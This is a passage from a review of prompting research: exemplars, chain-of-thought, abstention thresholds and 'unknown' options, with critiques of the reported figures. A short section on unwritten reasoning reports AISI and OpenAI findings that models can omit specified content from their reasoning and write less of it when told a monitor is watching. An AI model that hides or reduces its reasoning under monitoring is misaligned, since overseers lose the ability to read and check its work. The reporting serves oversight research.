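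This conclusion is correct, although Wang, Liang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. A number is divisible by 11 if the two sums are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so the sums must be equal. The model left out the condition that a number divisible by 22 must also end in an even digit. Without that condition, the count is 4,608 instead of 2,304. The exemplar from which the model copied the correct step may well have led the model to omit this condition.

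The example of a missed method is more convincing. The question was about choosing chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The exemplar had a similar rule, that no two neighbours could be chosen, and listed every pair this excluded. The same method would have given a list of forbidden triples for the new question, starting with chairs 1, 2 and 3. The model skipped the listing and assumed that the exemplar's rule against adjacent choices still applied.

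Selected cases like these show that both failures occur, but not how much of the lost accuracy each one explains. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested a simple repair. They let the model reason with one exemplar in view, then deleted the exemplar and had the model answer from the question and its own reasoning. This was more accurate than ordinary prompting with one exemplar, but less accurate than prompting without exemplars. So the exemplar does some of its harm when the model answers, and probably does the rest earlier, while the model reasons.

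### Extracting the idea and removing the solution

The full repair, Insight-to-Solve, uses several calls to the model. The model first compares the exemplar's question with the new one. It then reads the exemplar's solution and notes which ideas carry over. Finally, it solves the new question with these notes and the exemplar's question, but without the exemplar's solution, so it has no steps to copy. An extended version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

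Both versions scored higher on AIME than prompts without exemplars. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with votes over independently sampled answers for comparison:

| Model | No exemplar | Insight-to-Solve | Vote over 3 | Extended version | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
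| Qwen3, 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

The repair uses more computation than a single answer, so it needs to be compared with votes that also use more. Wang, Liang and colleagues compare the basic version with a vote over three answers, since each involves three calls that include the question. The repair is ahead by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, or two to four answers out of 150, and by no more than 0.2 points on GPQA. They consider the vote over 32 roughly comparable in computation to the extended version. The vote scores higher on AIME for all three models, while the extended version scores higher on GPQA for two of the three. The repair stops the exemplar from doing harm, but there is little sign that the exemplar helps more than the same number of extra calls would.

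GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, had the largest gain on AIME, from 34% to 48%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points. We would expect this if reasoning models benefit less from someone else's solution.

### Gains from more than a hundred solutions

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning. On mathematics, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B improved as the number of examples grew. Models not trained to reason, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable and often got worse.

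This need not contradict DeepSeek's warning. Chung and colleagues quantify gains only between 16 and 128 exemplars, which leaves open whether 128 are better than none. A score could drop with the first few exemplars and recover as more are added, as Gemini's did when Agarwal and colleagues swapped the meanings of labels.

The exemplars were also very different. Chung and colleagues used the solutions supplied with the test collections. Because 128 of these solutions had to fit into a window of 131,000 tokens, their average length was about 1,000 tokens or less, a fraction of the length of R1's reasoning. They did not normally choose exemplars that resembled the question. When they did, the most similar exemplars gave worse results on mathematics and detective stories than the least similar ones or the original set. The most similar exemplars worked better than the least similar ones for sorting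 bank customers' requests. Requests with similar wording usually belong in the same category, but geometry problems with similar wording may need different methods. Wang, Liang and colleagues retrieved exemplars by similarity, so they may have picked an especially harmful kind.

The gains are also less regular than Chung and colleagues suggest. This is the percentage of right answers with the exemplars in their original order:

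| Task and model | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Detective stories, Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Detective stories, GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

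Only GPT-5.2's score on detective stories improves at every step. Qwen3-14B's geometry score doesn't change until the last doubling of exemplars, and its score on detective stories is lower with 128 exemplars than with 16.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from the reasoning in the exemplars. Chung and colleagues kept all the geometry questions and answers but replaced every solution with a copy of the first one. Going from 16 to 128 exemplars still raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.6% to 65.8%, compared with 67.0% with the real solutions. For Qwen3-14B, about half the gain remained. Chung and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models learn procedures from the exemplars. That may be right, but nearly nine-tenths of Qwen3-8B's gain did not depend on having the right procedure.

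The rest could come from learning how to write the answer. Chung and colleagues accept only exact matches, and 76% in geometry is suspiciously low for a model as strong as GPT-5.2, so the scorer may have rejected some right answers written in a different notation. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) likewise concluded that exemplars mainly set the output format for strong models.

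#### The order of the solutions

With classification tasks, the order of the exemplars matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues shuffled the same exemplars five times and found the opposite for reasoning tasks. They suggest that exemplars work like lessons, which are easier to follow if each leads smoothly to the next. To measure this smoothness, they used an embedding model, which maps each exemplar to a point, with similar texts close together. They looked for an order in which the path through these points has few sharp turns.

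For GPT-5.2 with 64 geometry exemplars, this ordering raised accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%. But the model's best geometry score, 81.2%, came with 16 exemplars in a smooth order, and accuracy fell to 76.0% with 128. A smooth order also beat a deliberately jerky one in every comparison, which is good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more as exemplars are added. For GPT-5.2 on geometry, the smooth order's advantage shrank from 7.7 points with 16 exemplars to 0.6 with 128, although for Qwen3-14B it grew from 0.2 to 2.5.

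### Solutions in the model's own style

Chung and colleagues found that models did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the supplied ones, even when some of their own had wrong final answers. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, made a similar comparison on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Their three models are not reasoning models like R1, but two of them, Mathstral and Qwen2.5, had enough training on worked mathematics to write out steps without being asked. The table gives the percentage of right answers, using the best result over 1 to 16 exemplars in the last two columns:

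| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Exemplars from the dataset | Exemplars by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 |

Mathstral lost nearly 10 points with human-written exemplars and almost none with exemplars it had written itself, so the style of the exemplars must have caused most of the loss. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which exemplars guide the model but also distract it by requiring an unfamiliar style and format. Without exemplars, Llama often skipped the reasoning steps, so it gained far more from the guidance than it lost to the distraction.

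Their evidence for Qwen is weaker than they claim. They put its best score with dataset exemplars at 83.4%, five points below its score with the question alone, but their own results include the 87.6% in the table. They got the higher score by using a second prompt to ask the model to extract its final answer. With one exemplar, Qwen scored 86.9% this way and 3.0% when a simple parser searched for the dataset's answer marker.

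Exemplars can still help these models. Qwen and Llama reached 91.6% and 84.4% with exemplars they wrote under the instruction to think step by step, slightly better than with the instruction alone. But Pushkin and colleagues are right that few-shot CoT is a poor default for testing models like Mathstral, because it understates their ability and exaggerates the benefit of any new method compared with it.

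### Telling a reasoning model to think

The instruction to think step by step added 14 points for Llama but only 2.3 for Mathstral and Qwen. It should add even less for a model that always reasons before answering. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) compared this instruction with one to answer directly. The study ran each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt on five ordinary models and three reasoning models.

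The instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests took 20% to 80% longer. Among the ordinary models, the gains ranged from 4.4 points (not significant) for GPT-4o-mini to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These larger gains are partly due to the baseline, which forbade explanation, whereas many ordinary models now write some reasoning by default. Leaving out the instruction without forbidding explanation would therefore reduce accuracy by less than these gains suggest.

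Meincke and colleagues also measured consistency by counting the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs. CoT often lowered this score. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1, four times its drop in average accuracy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1.

A small increase in random errors is enough to produce such losses. If a model is right 99% of the time on an easy question, it has a 78% chance of getting all 25 runs right. At 97%, the chance is 47%. CoT can therefore raise the average by helping with hard questions while making occasional mistakes more common on easy ones. A hospital that relies on a single answer each time has reason to care about consistency, while a tester who takes a majority vote can ignore most occasional mistakes.

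### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's advice for its newer models goes beyond dropping CoT prompts. Its September 2026 developer post, *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, recommends reviewing old instructions to avoid filling the context with material the model no longer needs. Eric Provencher, who wrote the post, says coding agents used to require a lot of "handholding and scaffolding" and no longer do.

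OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) focuses on giving the model a clear assignment and defining the output. Provencher, quoted in *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026), explains that models now handle ambiguity better, "so overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped". Khan (2025) reports such a reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5, called the "Prompting Inversion".

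Even an instruction about length can become outdated. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default, and *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests reconsidering prompts that tell the model to be concise.

This advice comes from experience with agents that had accumulated long instruction files, so it is not direct evidence about the effect of three exemplars in a test prompt. But the advice and the experiments both support retesting prompt structure written for an older model when moving to a new one.

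Developers now control the amount of reasoning mainly through the reasoning effort setting, which runs from low to maximum. Some GPT-6 models also accept "none", but OpenAI does not offer this for GPT-6 Astra, so testers can't use the setting to get a no-reasoning baseline for that model. Telling the model to answer directly may shorten only the text that the user sees.

### Hard problems without written steps

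The newest models also depend less on written reasoning. AISI has been measuring the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models in AISI's tests. Both times are estimates of difficulty; students were not timed.

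This shows that the limit on how much computation a model can do per token is much higher than it was, though it doesn't refute the argument that there is a limit. On problems below the limit, a CoT prompt may add little even in mathematics, where it used to help most. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that unwritten reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to the network's design. So the trend is likely to continue as models grow.

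AISI is mainly concerned with oversight, since people who monitor AI agents for misbehaviour often rely on reading the agents' reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

The written steps that a tester sees may leave out much of the work behind an answer, and the prompt can affect what they contain. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

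## Recall and abstention: how prompt structure changes when a model commits to an answer

A prompt can change a model's score without changing what the model knows or how well it reasons, because it can change how much evidence the model requires before it commits to an answer. Two radiologists who read scans equally well can differ in the same way if one reports anything suspicious and the other waits for clear signs. A model that requires more evidence misses more true cases or abstains more often, but the answers it does give are more often right.

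### The commitment threshold

The commitment threshold is the amount of evidence a model needs before it gives a particular answer. It describes the model's behaviour and may not correspond to any number inside the network. With voting, the tester can set a threshold by hand.

Suppose a model reads tumour reports with sampling switched on. It flags progression in 60% of samples if the cancer has progressed and in 10% if it has not. The tester takes five samples per report and accepts a flag only if at least four of them agree. If the samples are independent, the chances of a flag are

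```
progressed:      5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.337
not progressed:  5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.0005
```

Recall therefore falls from 60% to 34%, and false alarms fall from 10% to under 0.1%. The table shows every possible rule, for 40 reports with progression and 60 without:

| Rule | Recall | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample only | 60% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% | 62% | 0.76 |
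| At least 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% | 88% | 0.90 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.9% | 98% | 0.81 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.05% | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| All 5 | 8% | 0.001% | over 99.9% | 0.14 |

The last five rows use the same five answers, so the model's knowledge is the same in each, but F1 rises from 0.76 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.14. Changing the threshold alone can therefore make F1 rise and fall.

A majority vote, three of five samples, raises recall to 68% because the model flags a true case more than half the time. If it flagged true cases in only 40% of samples, a majority vote would lower recall to 32%, since voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. Real reports also differ in difficulty, so voting will find some true cases more reliably and miss others more often.

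The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that has probability p of being right gains by answering if

```
p − c × (1 − p) > 0,   that is, if   p > c / (1 + c)
```

If wrong answers lose no points, a model should always answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%, and if it loses nine times as many, when its confidence is above 90%. Ordinary accuracy deducts nothing for wrong answers, so it penalises every abstention on a question that the model had any chance of getting right.

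To tell a change of threshold from a change in ability, a tester needs both recall (the share of true cases the model flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of false cases it flags). A lower threshold raises both. If recall rises while the false alarm rate stays the same or falls, the model has become better at telling true cases from false ones. The same test works for abstention, where recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains and the false alarm rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

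### Detailed definitions can find cases or exclude them

The United States keeps a register of violent deaths, for which trained staff read investigators' reports and record the circumstances of each death. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on this task for 25 circumstances that take some inference to recognise. One prompt gave only the name of the circumstance, while the other added its definition, the coding rules, and examples of cases to include and exclude.

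The detailed prompt raised the average F1 from 0.855 to 0.883, but F1 rose for only 15 circumstances and fell for ten. The largest gain, 50.3 points, was for household substance abuse. With the short prompt, GPT-5.2 set far too low a threshold and tended to count any mention of substance use. The detailed prompt corrected this with the definition, which counts the circumstance only if the victim is a child and someone else in the household uses the substance.

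That one category accounts for most of the average improvement. The other 24 gained only 0.8 points on average. GPT-5.2's F1 in that category was 0.309 with the short prompt. Martin and colleagues aimed for 100 true and 100 false cases per circumstance, and a model that always answered "yes" on such a sample would have an F1 of 0.67. So if overcounting was the problem, true cases must have been much rarer in this category.

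The largest loss was 10.9 points, for "other addiction", the register's category for addictions other than alcohol or drugs. Martin and colleagues think the examples were probably too narrow, so the model rejected valid cases that did not match them. This would be a loss of recall, but F1 alone can't confirm it, because extra false alarms also lower F1. The short prompt may also have contributed to the difference, because it included the instruction "When in doubt, code 'Yes'", which explicitly calls for a low threshold.

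Martin and colleagues also found a way to predict which circumstances benefit from a detailed prompt. They scored the coding manual's examples of cases to exclude. An example scored high if it sounded like a true case but failed on some condition, such as a couple who argued constantly without any specific incident. Detailed prompts raised the average F1 from 0.792 to 0.887 for the ten circumstances with high scores, but lowered it from 0.897 to 0.880 for the other 15. This would make sense if definitions mainly help when a term's ordinary meaning is broader than its official one. The scoring rule uses a hand-picked list of words and a cut-off chosen for this manual, so it needs to be tested on another manual.

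Exemplars can also lower the threshold, as when Khalid and colleagues' three exemplars made Llama 3.1 8B answer "yes" for most abstracts.

### Structure that directs the search

A different kind of structure, a list of areas to check, helps a model look in more places. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, planted 40 violations of a journal's rules in an invented manuscript. One prompt asked for every violation. Another used the same rules and manuscript but listed eight areas to check, taken from the section headings of the journal's instructions.

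Of the 14 models tested with both prompts, nine found more violations with the checklist, two found fewer and three found none with either. The largest gains came from models that had found none with the open request, so the checklist may mainly have helped those models produce a usable answer. Among the seven models that produced output under both prompts, the change ranged from two fewer violations to 11 more.

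The checklist's effect also depended on the type of violation. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model found 29 violations without the checklist and 33 with it, but all of the gain was on violations visible at a single place in the text, such as an overlong abstract. It found one fewer of those that required comparing two places or noticing that something was missing. An earlier Qwen model of the same size improved from 23 to 30, with gains on both kinds.

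The added structure seems to have made the models check rules that they would otherwise have skipped. A lower threshold for reporting violations is not a good explanation for these gains, because there were few false alarms. Ozaki also ran models on a corrected version of the manuscript, where the right output was an empty list. With the checklist, the first Qwen model reported at most one violation there. A third Qwen model found 26 violations in the original manuscript with the open request and 32 when it checked each area in a separate call, while its false alarms on the corrected version rose only from zero to one. We can't say how often this would happen elsewhere, because the evidence comes from one manuscript and one set of rules.

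#### Stopping too soon

In an interview, a model also has to decide when it has heard enough. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REQELICITGYM*, had seven models interview a simulated customer who wanted a website. The customer, played by another model, had about six unstated wishes on average and revealed one only if the interviewer asked about it. The interviewer could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and could stop whenever it chose. Recall here is the share of the unstated wishes that it uncovered:

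| Model | Questions, without → with CoT | Recall, without → with CoT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 → 5.7 | 32% → 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 → 8.1 | 13% → 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 → 6.9 | 11% → 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 8% → 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 → 5.5 | 19% → 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 → 4.5 | 15% → 20% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 → 4.5 | 13% → 14% |

CoT lowered recall for four models, all of which also asked fewer questions, and raised it for the two that asked more. The losses probably occurred because reasoning made some models more likely to conclude that they had enough information. Recall can therefore fall when a model commits to an answer too early, as well as when it requires too much evidence.

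The extra questions were often wasted. GPT-5.2, for example, asked 12 more without CoT and gained only two points of recall. Jin and colleagues also report that CoT improved the efficiency of questioning in all seven models. Their measure gives higher scores for asking useful questions early, and compares each interview with the best possible one of the same length. An interviewer that stops after a few good questions therefore scores high even if it has missed most of what the customer wants.

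### Adding an "unknown" option

The most direct way to let a model abstain is to add "unknown" to the list of answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added this option to 1,000 logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, and that all had a definite answer. Across DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the extra option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, to about 60%. The models chose "unknown" 34.5% of the time.

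Adding the same option to four sets of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. On the logic questions, the models chose the option almost as often when Ling and colleagues replaced "unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "triangular" or "cerulean", and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option to a different position changed how often they chose it by at most 4.1 points.

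#### How many abstentions came from the prompt

Ling and colleagues conclude that between 32% and 41% of the "unknown" answers came from the prompt, and that the models could have answered those questions. The lower figure comes from asking the same questions again without the option. The models got 66.1% right. If they know the answer to a share α of these questions and guess between true and false on the rest, then

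```
0.661 = α + (1 − α) × 0.5,   so   α = 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 0.32
```

The higher figure comes from the reasoning that the models wrote before answering "unknown". A second program classified this reasoning as supporting the right conclusion in 40.6% of cases, the wrong one in 37.4%, and neither in the rest.

The second estimate adds almost nothing. When the reasoning did support an answer, it was the right one only 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss (p = 0.26). Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the first estimate, but they still present the two as agreeing. Correcting the 52% for guessing in the same way as the 66.1% leaves only 4% of those cases.

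The 32% is also uncertain, because the calculation assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that was about 66% sure of each answer would produce the same result. By the formula above, it would then be right to abstain whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the reward for a right one. So Ling and colleagues have shown that the models could do better than chance on these questions, but not that the models' uncertainty was false.

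On FLD, the harder of the two logic collections, GPT-5.4-nano chose "unknown" for 69.4% of the questions. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest case of a model abstaining for reasons other than genuine uncertainty, because it had answered 61.9% of all the questions correctly without that option. But when they asked it again about the questions it had abstained on, it got only 52.5% right, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.39). This suggests that its abstentions were mostly justified.

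#### A third option changes the question

The extra option may also have changed the task itself. In a logic problem, "unknown" can mean that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. If "true" and "false" are the only options, a model that fails to prove a conclusion can infer that it is probably false. With a third option, the same failure suggests "unknown". This would explain why abstention rose with the number of steps in the proof, and why multiple-choice questions about science or medicine were hardly affected. It would also explain the result with random words, since a third option beside "true" and "false" has no other obvious meaning.

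On the whole, the models were more likely to abstain when they would otherwise have been wrong. Accuracy was about 91% on the questions they still answered, compared with 79% on all questions without the option to abstain. They also chose "unknown" for 85.1% of a separate set of questions where it was the right answer, compared with 34.5% of answerable ones. For every 100 answerable questions, the option removed about 20 right answers and prevented about 15 wrong ones. It therefore lowers a score that counts only right answers, but raises one that deducts at least 1.4 times as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one.

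Ling and colleagues have good evidence that training affects how models respond to an "unknown" option. They compared Gemma models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the two smaller models, tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of "unknown" answers to answerable questions. In the two larger models, tuning still raised accuracy, but the rate of "unknown" answers differed much less between the tuned and untuned versions. Adding an "unknown" option to a benchmark may therefore penalise small models more than large ones.

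### Telling a model when to abstain

Instructing a model to abstain when information is missing can have a much larger effect than merely giving it the option. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested this on 3,272 questions that people might ask a household robot. Half were answerable. The other half lacked information the robot needed. For example, a question might refer to "the white cabinet" in a room with several. People recognised 91% of the questions that called for abstention, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43%.

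Wu and colleagues then added instructions about abstaining to the prompt of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can process images. With the coarser of two versions, its abstention recall rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the precision of its abstentions fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. They ran the same test on a system called HM-EQA, which moves around a building to look for the answer. Because half the questions were answerable, their figures also give the share of answerable questions on which each system abstained:

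| System and prompt | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no instruction | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coarse instruction | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine instruction | 62% | 41% |
| HM-EQA, no instruction | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA, coarse instruction | 82% | 65% |
| HM-EQA, fine instruction | 99% | 100% |

For the small model, both rates rose by nearly the same amount, and its overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer stayed at about 60%. It was no better at recognising unanswerable questions, and almost all that changed was its threshold for answering. HM-EQA became somewhat better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones with the coarse instruction, but it refused nearly everything with the fine one.

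Abstention F1 does not reveal this failure. HM-EQA's F1 rose from 37% without an instruction to 66% with the fine one, its highest score, even though the instruction had made an already weak system useless. Abstaining on every question would have produced almost exactly the same score.

#### A gate with an explicit threshold

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) splits the decision into steps instead of relying on one instruction. The model first lists the facts it would need to answer the question, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average reaches a threshold set by the tester, the model answers using the facts that passed. Otherwise, it abstains. Şenol tried this with 11 models on the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

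With the threshold at 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right. With ordinary CoT, they had to answer every question and got 86.9% right. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 13.1% to 8.9% with the threshold, and all 11 models improved on both measures.

The gate also lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 86.9% to 78.7%. It prevented about two right answers for every wrong one, so it helps overall only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The questions on which it abstained were harder than average, since, based on these averages, CoT would have been right on about two-thirds of them, compared with 87% overall.

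The threshold gave only coarse control over coverage. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered it by another six points. Few of the models' average ratings apparently fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Şenol does not treat the ratings as true probabilities, and a tester would need to find a useful threshold for each model.

It is also unclear how much the three-call procedure added. Neither baseline allowed abstention, and none of the 17 conditions simply offered "unknown" as an answer in a single prompt. A single call with that option might have produced some of the improvement.

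### Exemplars and CoT had little effect in medicine

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that exemplars and CoT barely change abstention, which suggests that not all prompt structure shifts the threshold. They took multiple-choice questions from two collections used to prepare doctors for exams and made a second version of each question by removing details needed for the answer. They tested both versions with and without an option to abstain.

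Choosing exemplars similar to the question and asking for step-by-step reasoning both had negligible effects on the rate of abstention. Including an explicit option to abstain had a far larger effect, but this is partly by construction, since a model that must choose a listed answer can't abstain unless abstaining is listed. The small effects of exemplars and step-by-step reasoning are more informative, because those comparisons kept the option the same.

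One possible explanation is that the exemplars contained only answered questions, which give a model no reason to abstain. Including some abstentions that pointed out the missing detail might have had a larger effect. Similarly, a request for reasoning tells the model to work towards an answer without telling it to check whether one exists.

The models abstained far too rarely. In a sample of the questions with details removed, human reviewers judged abstention appropriate in 77.6% of cases. The tested model's abstentions had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 13.2%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstained unnecessarily, but random abstention would have had a precision of about 77.6%. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions with seven abstentions, five of them appropriate. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the model could recognise the questions that lacked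 information.

### Disagreement between prompts as a reason to abstain

A tester can also use prompt structure to decide whether to trust an answer rather than to produce one. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 questions that combine several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They asked each question directly and also broke it into smaller ones (which countries were the founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north). They asked the smaller questions all at once in one version and one at a time in another.

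Breaking a question into smaller ones helped models with up to 72 billion parameters but gave the strongest ones little benefit. On Bamboogle, one of six test collections, giving Qwen2.5-72B all the smaller questions at once raised its accuracy from 31.7% to 58.5%. GPT-5.1 started at 84.6% and gained only 3.2 points. On the hardest collection, GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points when asked the smaller questions one at a time.

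Even so, the tester can use the second answer to decide when the model should abstain. If the direct and step-by-step answers differ, the tester has the model say "I don't know". Otherwise the tester keeps the direct answer. This sets a higher bar for committing to an answer without asking the model to rate its own confidence. Madhwal and colleagues report that the method detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty.

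Their "reliability multiplier" overstates the case for the method. It divides the number of right direct answers that agree with the step-by-step answer by the number that do not, and it exceeds 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it leaves out wrong direct answers, and the method works only if those agree less often than right ones. Suppose direct answers are right 70% of the time and 90% of the right ones agree. The multiplier is then 9, however many of the wrong ones agree. If 40% of the wrong ones agree, the model answers 75% of the questions and gets 84% of those right. If 90% of the wrong ones agree, it answers 90% of the questions and still gets only 70% of those right.

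The comparison with other measures of uncertainty is better evidence because those tests count the wrong answers. Agreement between different prompts may also be a better guide to correctness than agreement between repeated samples, which was a poor guide in Bahuguna's tests on hard science questions. A mistake that a model makes every time it reads the full question may disappear when it has to look up each fact separately.

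Someone has to break up the question first. Madhwal and colleagues checked every breakdown by hand, so that a bad one could not cause a disagreement. If a model wrote its own breakdowns, errors in them would cause some disagreements, and the model would abstain on questions it had answered correctly.

### When to expect more or less abstention

Prompt structure should raise a model's threshold for committing to an answer when it adds conditions that the case must meet, such as a list of exclusions, or offers another acceptable response, such as "unknown". It should lower the threshold when it makes an answer seem more likely or more expected, as when most of the exemplars are positive.

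Written reasoning might reveal that a question lacks an essential detail, or it might supply a plausible argument for an answer that the model would otherwise have doubted. The second effect seems to be stronger in models trained to reason at length. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the Qwen3-VL models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, abstention recall was 31.3% without reasoning and 21.7% with it, while the precision of abstentions rose from 87.5% to 91.7%. The eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The reasoning versions abstained less on both answerable and unanswerable questions, which is consistent with a greater readiness to answer. In the smallest model, with two billion parameters, abstention recall rose slightly.

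In the medical tests, turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen models also reduced abstention slightly but consistently. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason makes them abstain less, and Ling and colleagues cite its estimate of a 24% loss in abstention performance.

The usual training reward gives a reason to expect this. If a program gives one point for a correct final answer and zero for anything else, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. This is the c = 0 case of the cost formula, so the model should learn to answer however unsure it is.

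A different reward can reduce the problem, but its details matter. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about who held a position or was married to someone at a given time. Their reward gave one point for saying "no answer" to an unanswerable question and up to two for correctly answering an answerable one. Wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions earned nothing or almost nothing. Compared with training only on worked examples, this raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised by 20%.

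Even this reward doesn't encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure. On an answerable question, abstaining earns nothing, while a guess might earn two points. Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy but still carried a risk of overconfidence. To train a model to abstain when it is unsure of the answer to an answerable question, the reward would have to score a wrong answer lower than an abstention.

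Majority voting should make abstention more all-or-nothing. If a model says "unknown" in 30% of its samples for a question, the majority of five samples will be "unknown" only 16% of the time, but at 70% this rises to 84%. The effect will be small if each model abstains on mostly the same questions each time. When Ling and colleagues repeated the logic questions on which their models had abstained, the models chose "unknown" in all three new attempts for 66.1% of those questions.

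There is little direct evidence on voting, because none of these studies reports recall and abstention separately for exemplars, CoT and voting together. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison of methods, testing six kinds of prompt on 15 models that extracted facts from medical reports in three languages. Across 105 combinations of model and task, a series of linked smaller questions was the best prompt in 37, three exemplars in 28, one exemplar in 13, self-consistency in 11, CoT in 10 and a zero-shot prompt in 6.

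For categories such as whether a tumour is present, Spaanderman and colleagues scored models by balanced accuracy, which stays the same if a prompt raises recall by ten points and lowers specificity by ten. Their results can therefore help a hospital choose a prompt with a good overall score, but not one that misses fewer tumours. Machcha and colleagues measured abstention separately, but only for exemplars and CoT.

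## Whether a lower score reflects the model or the scoring
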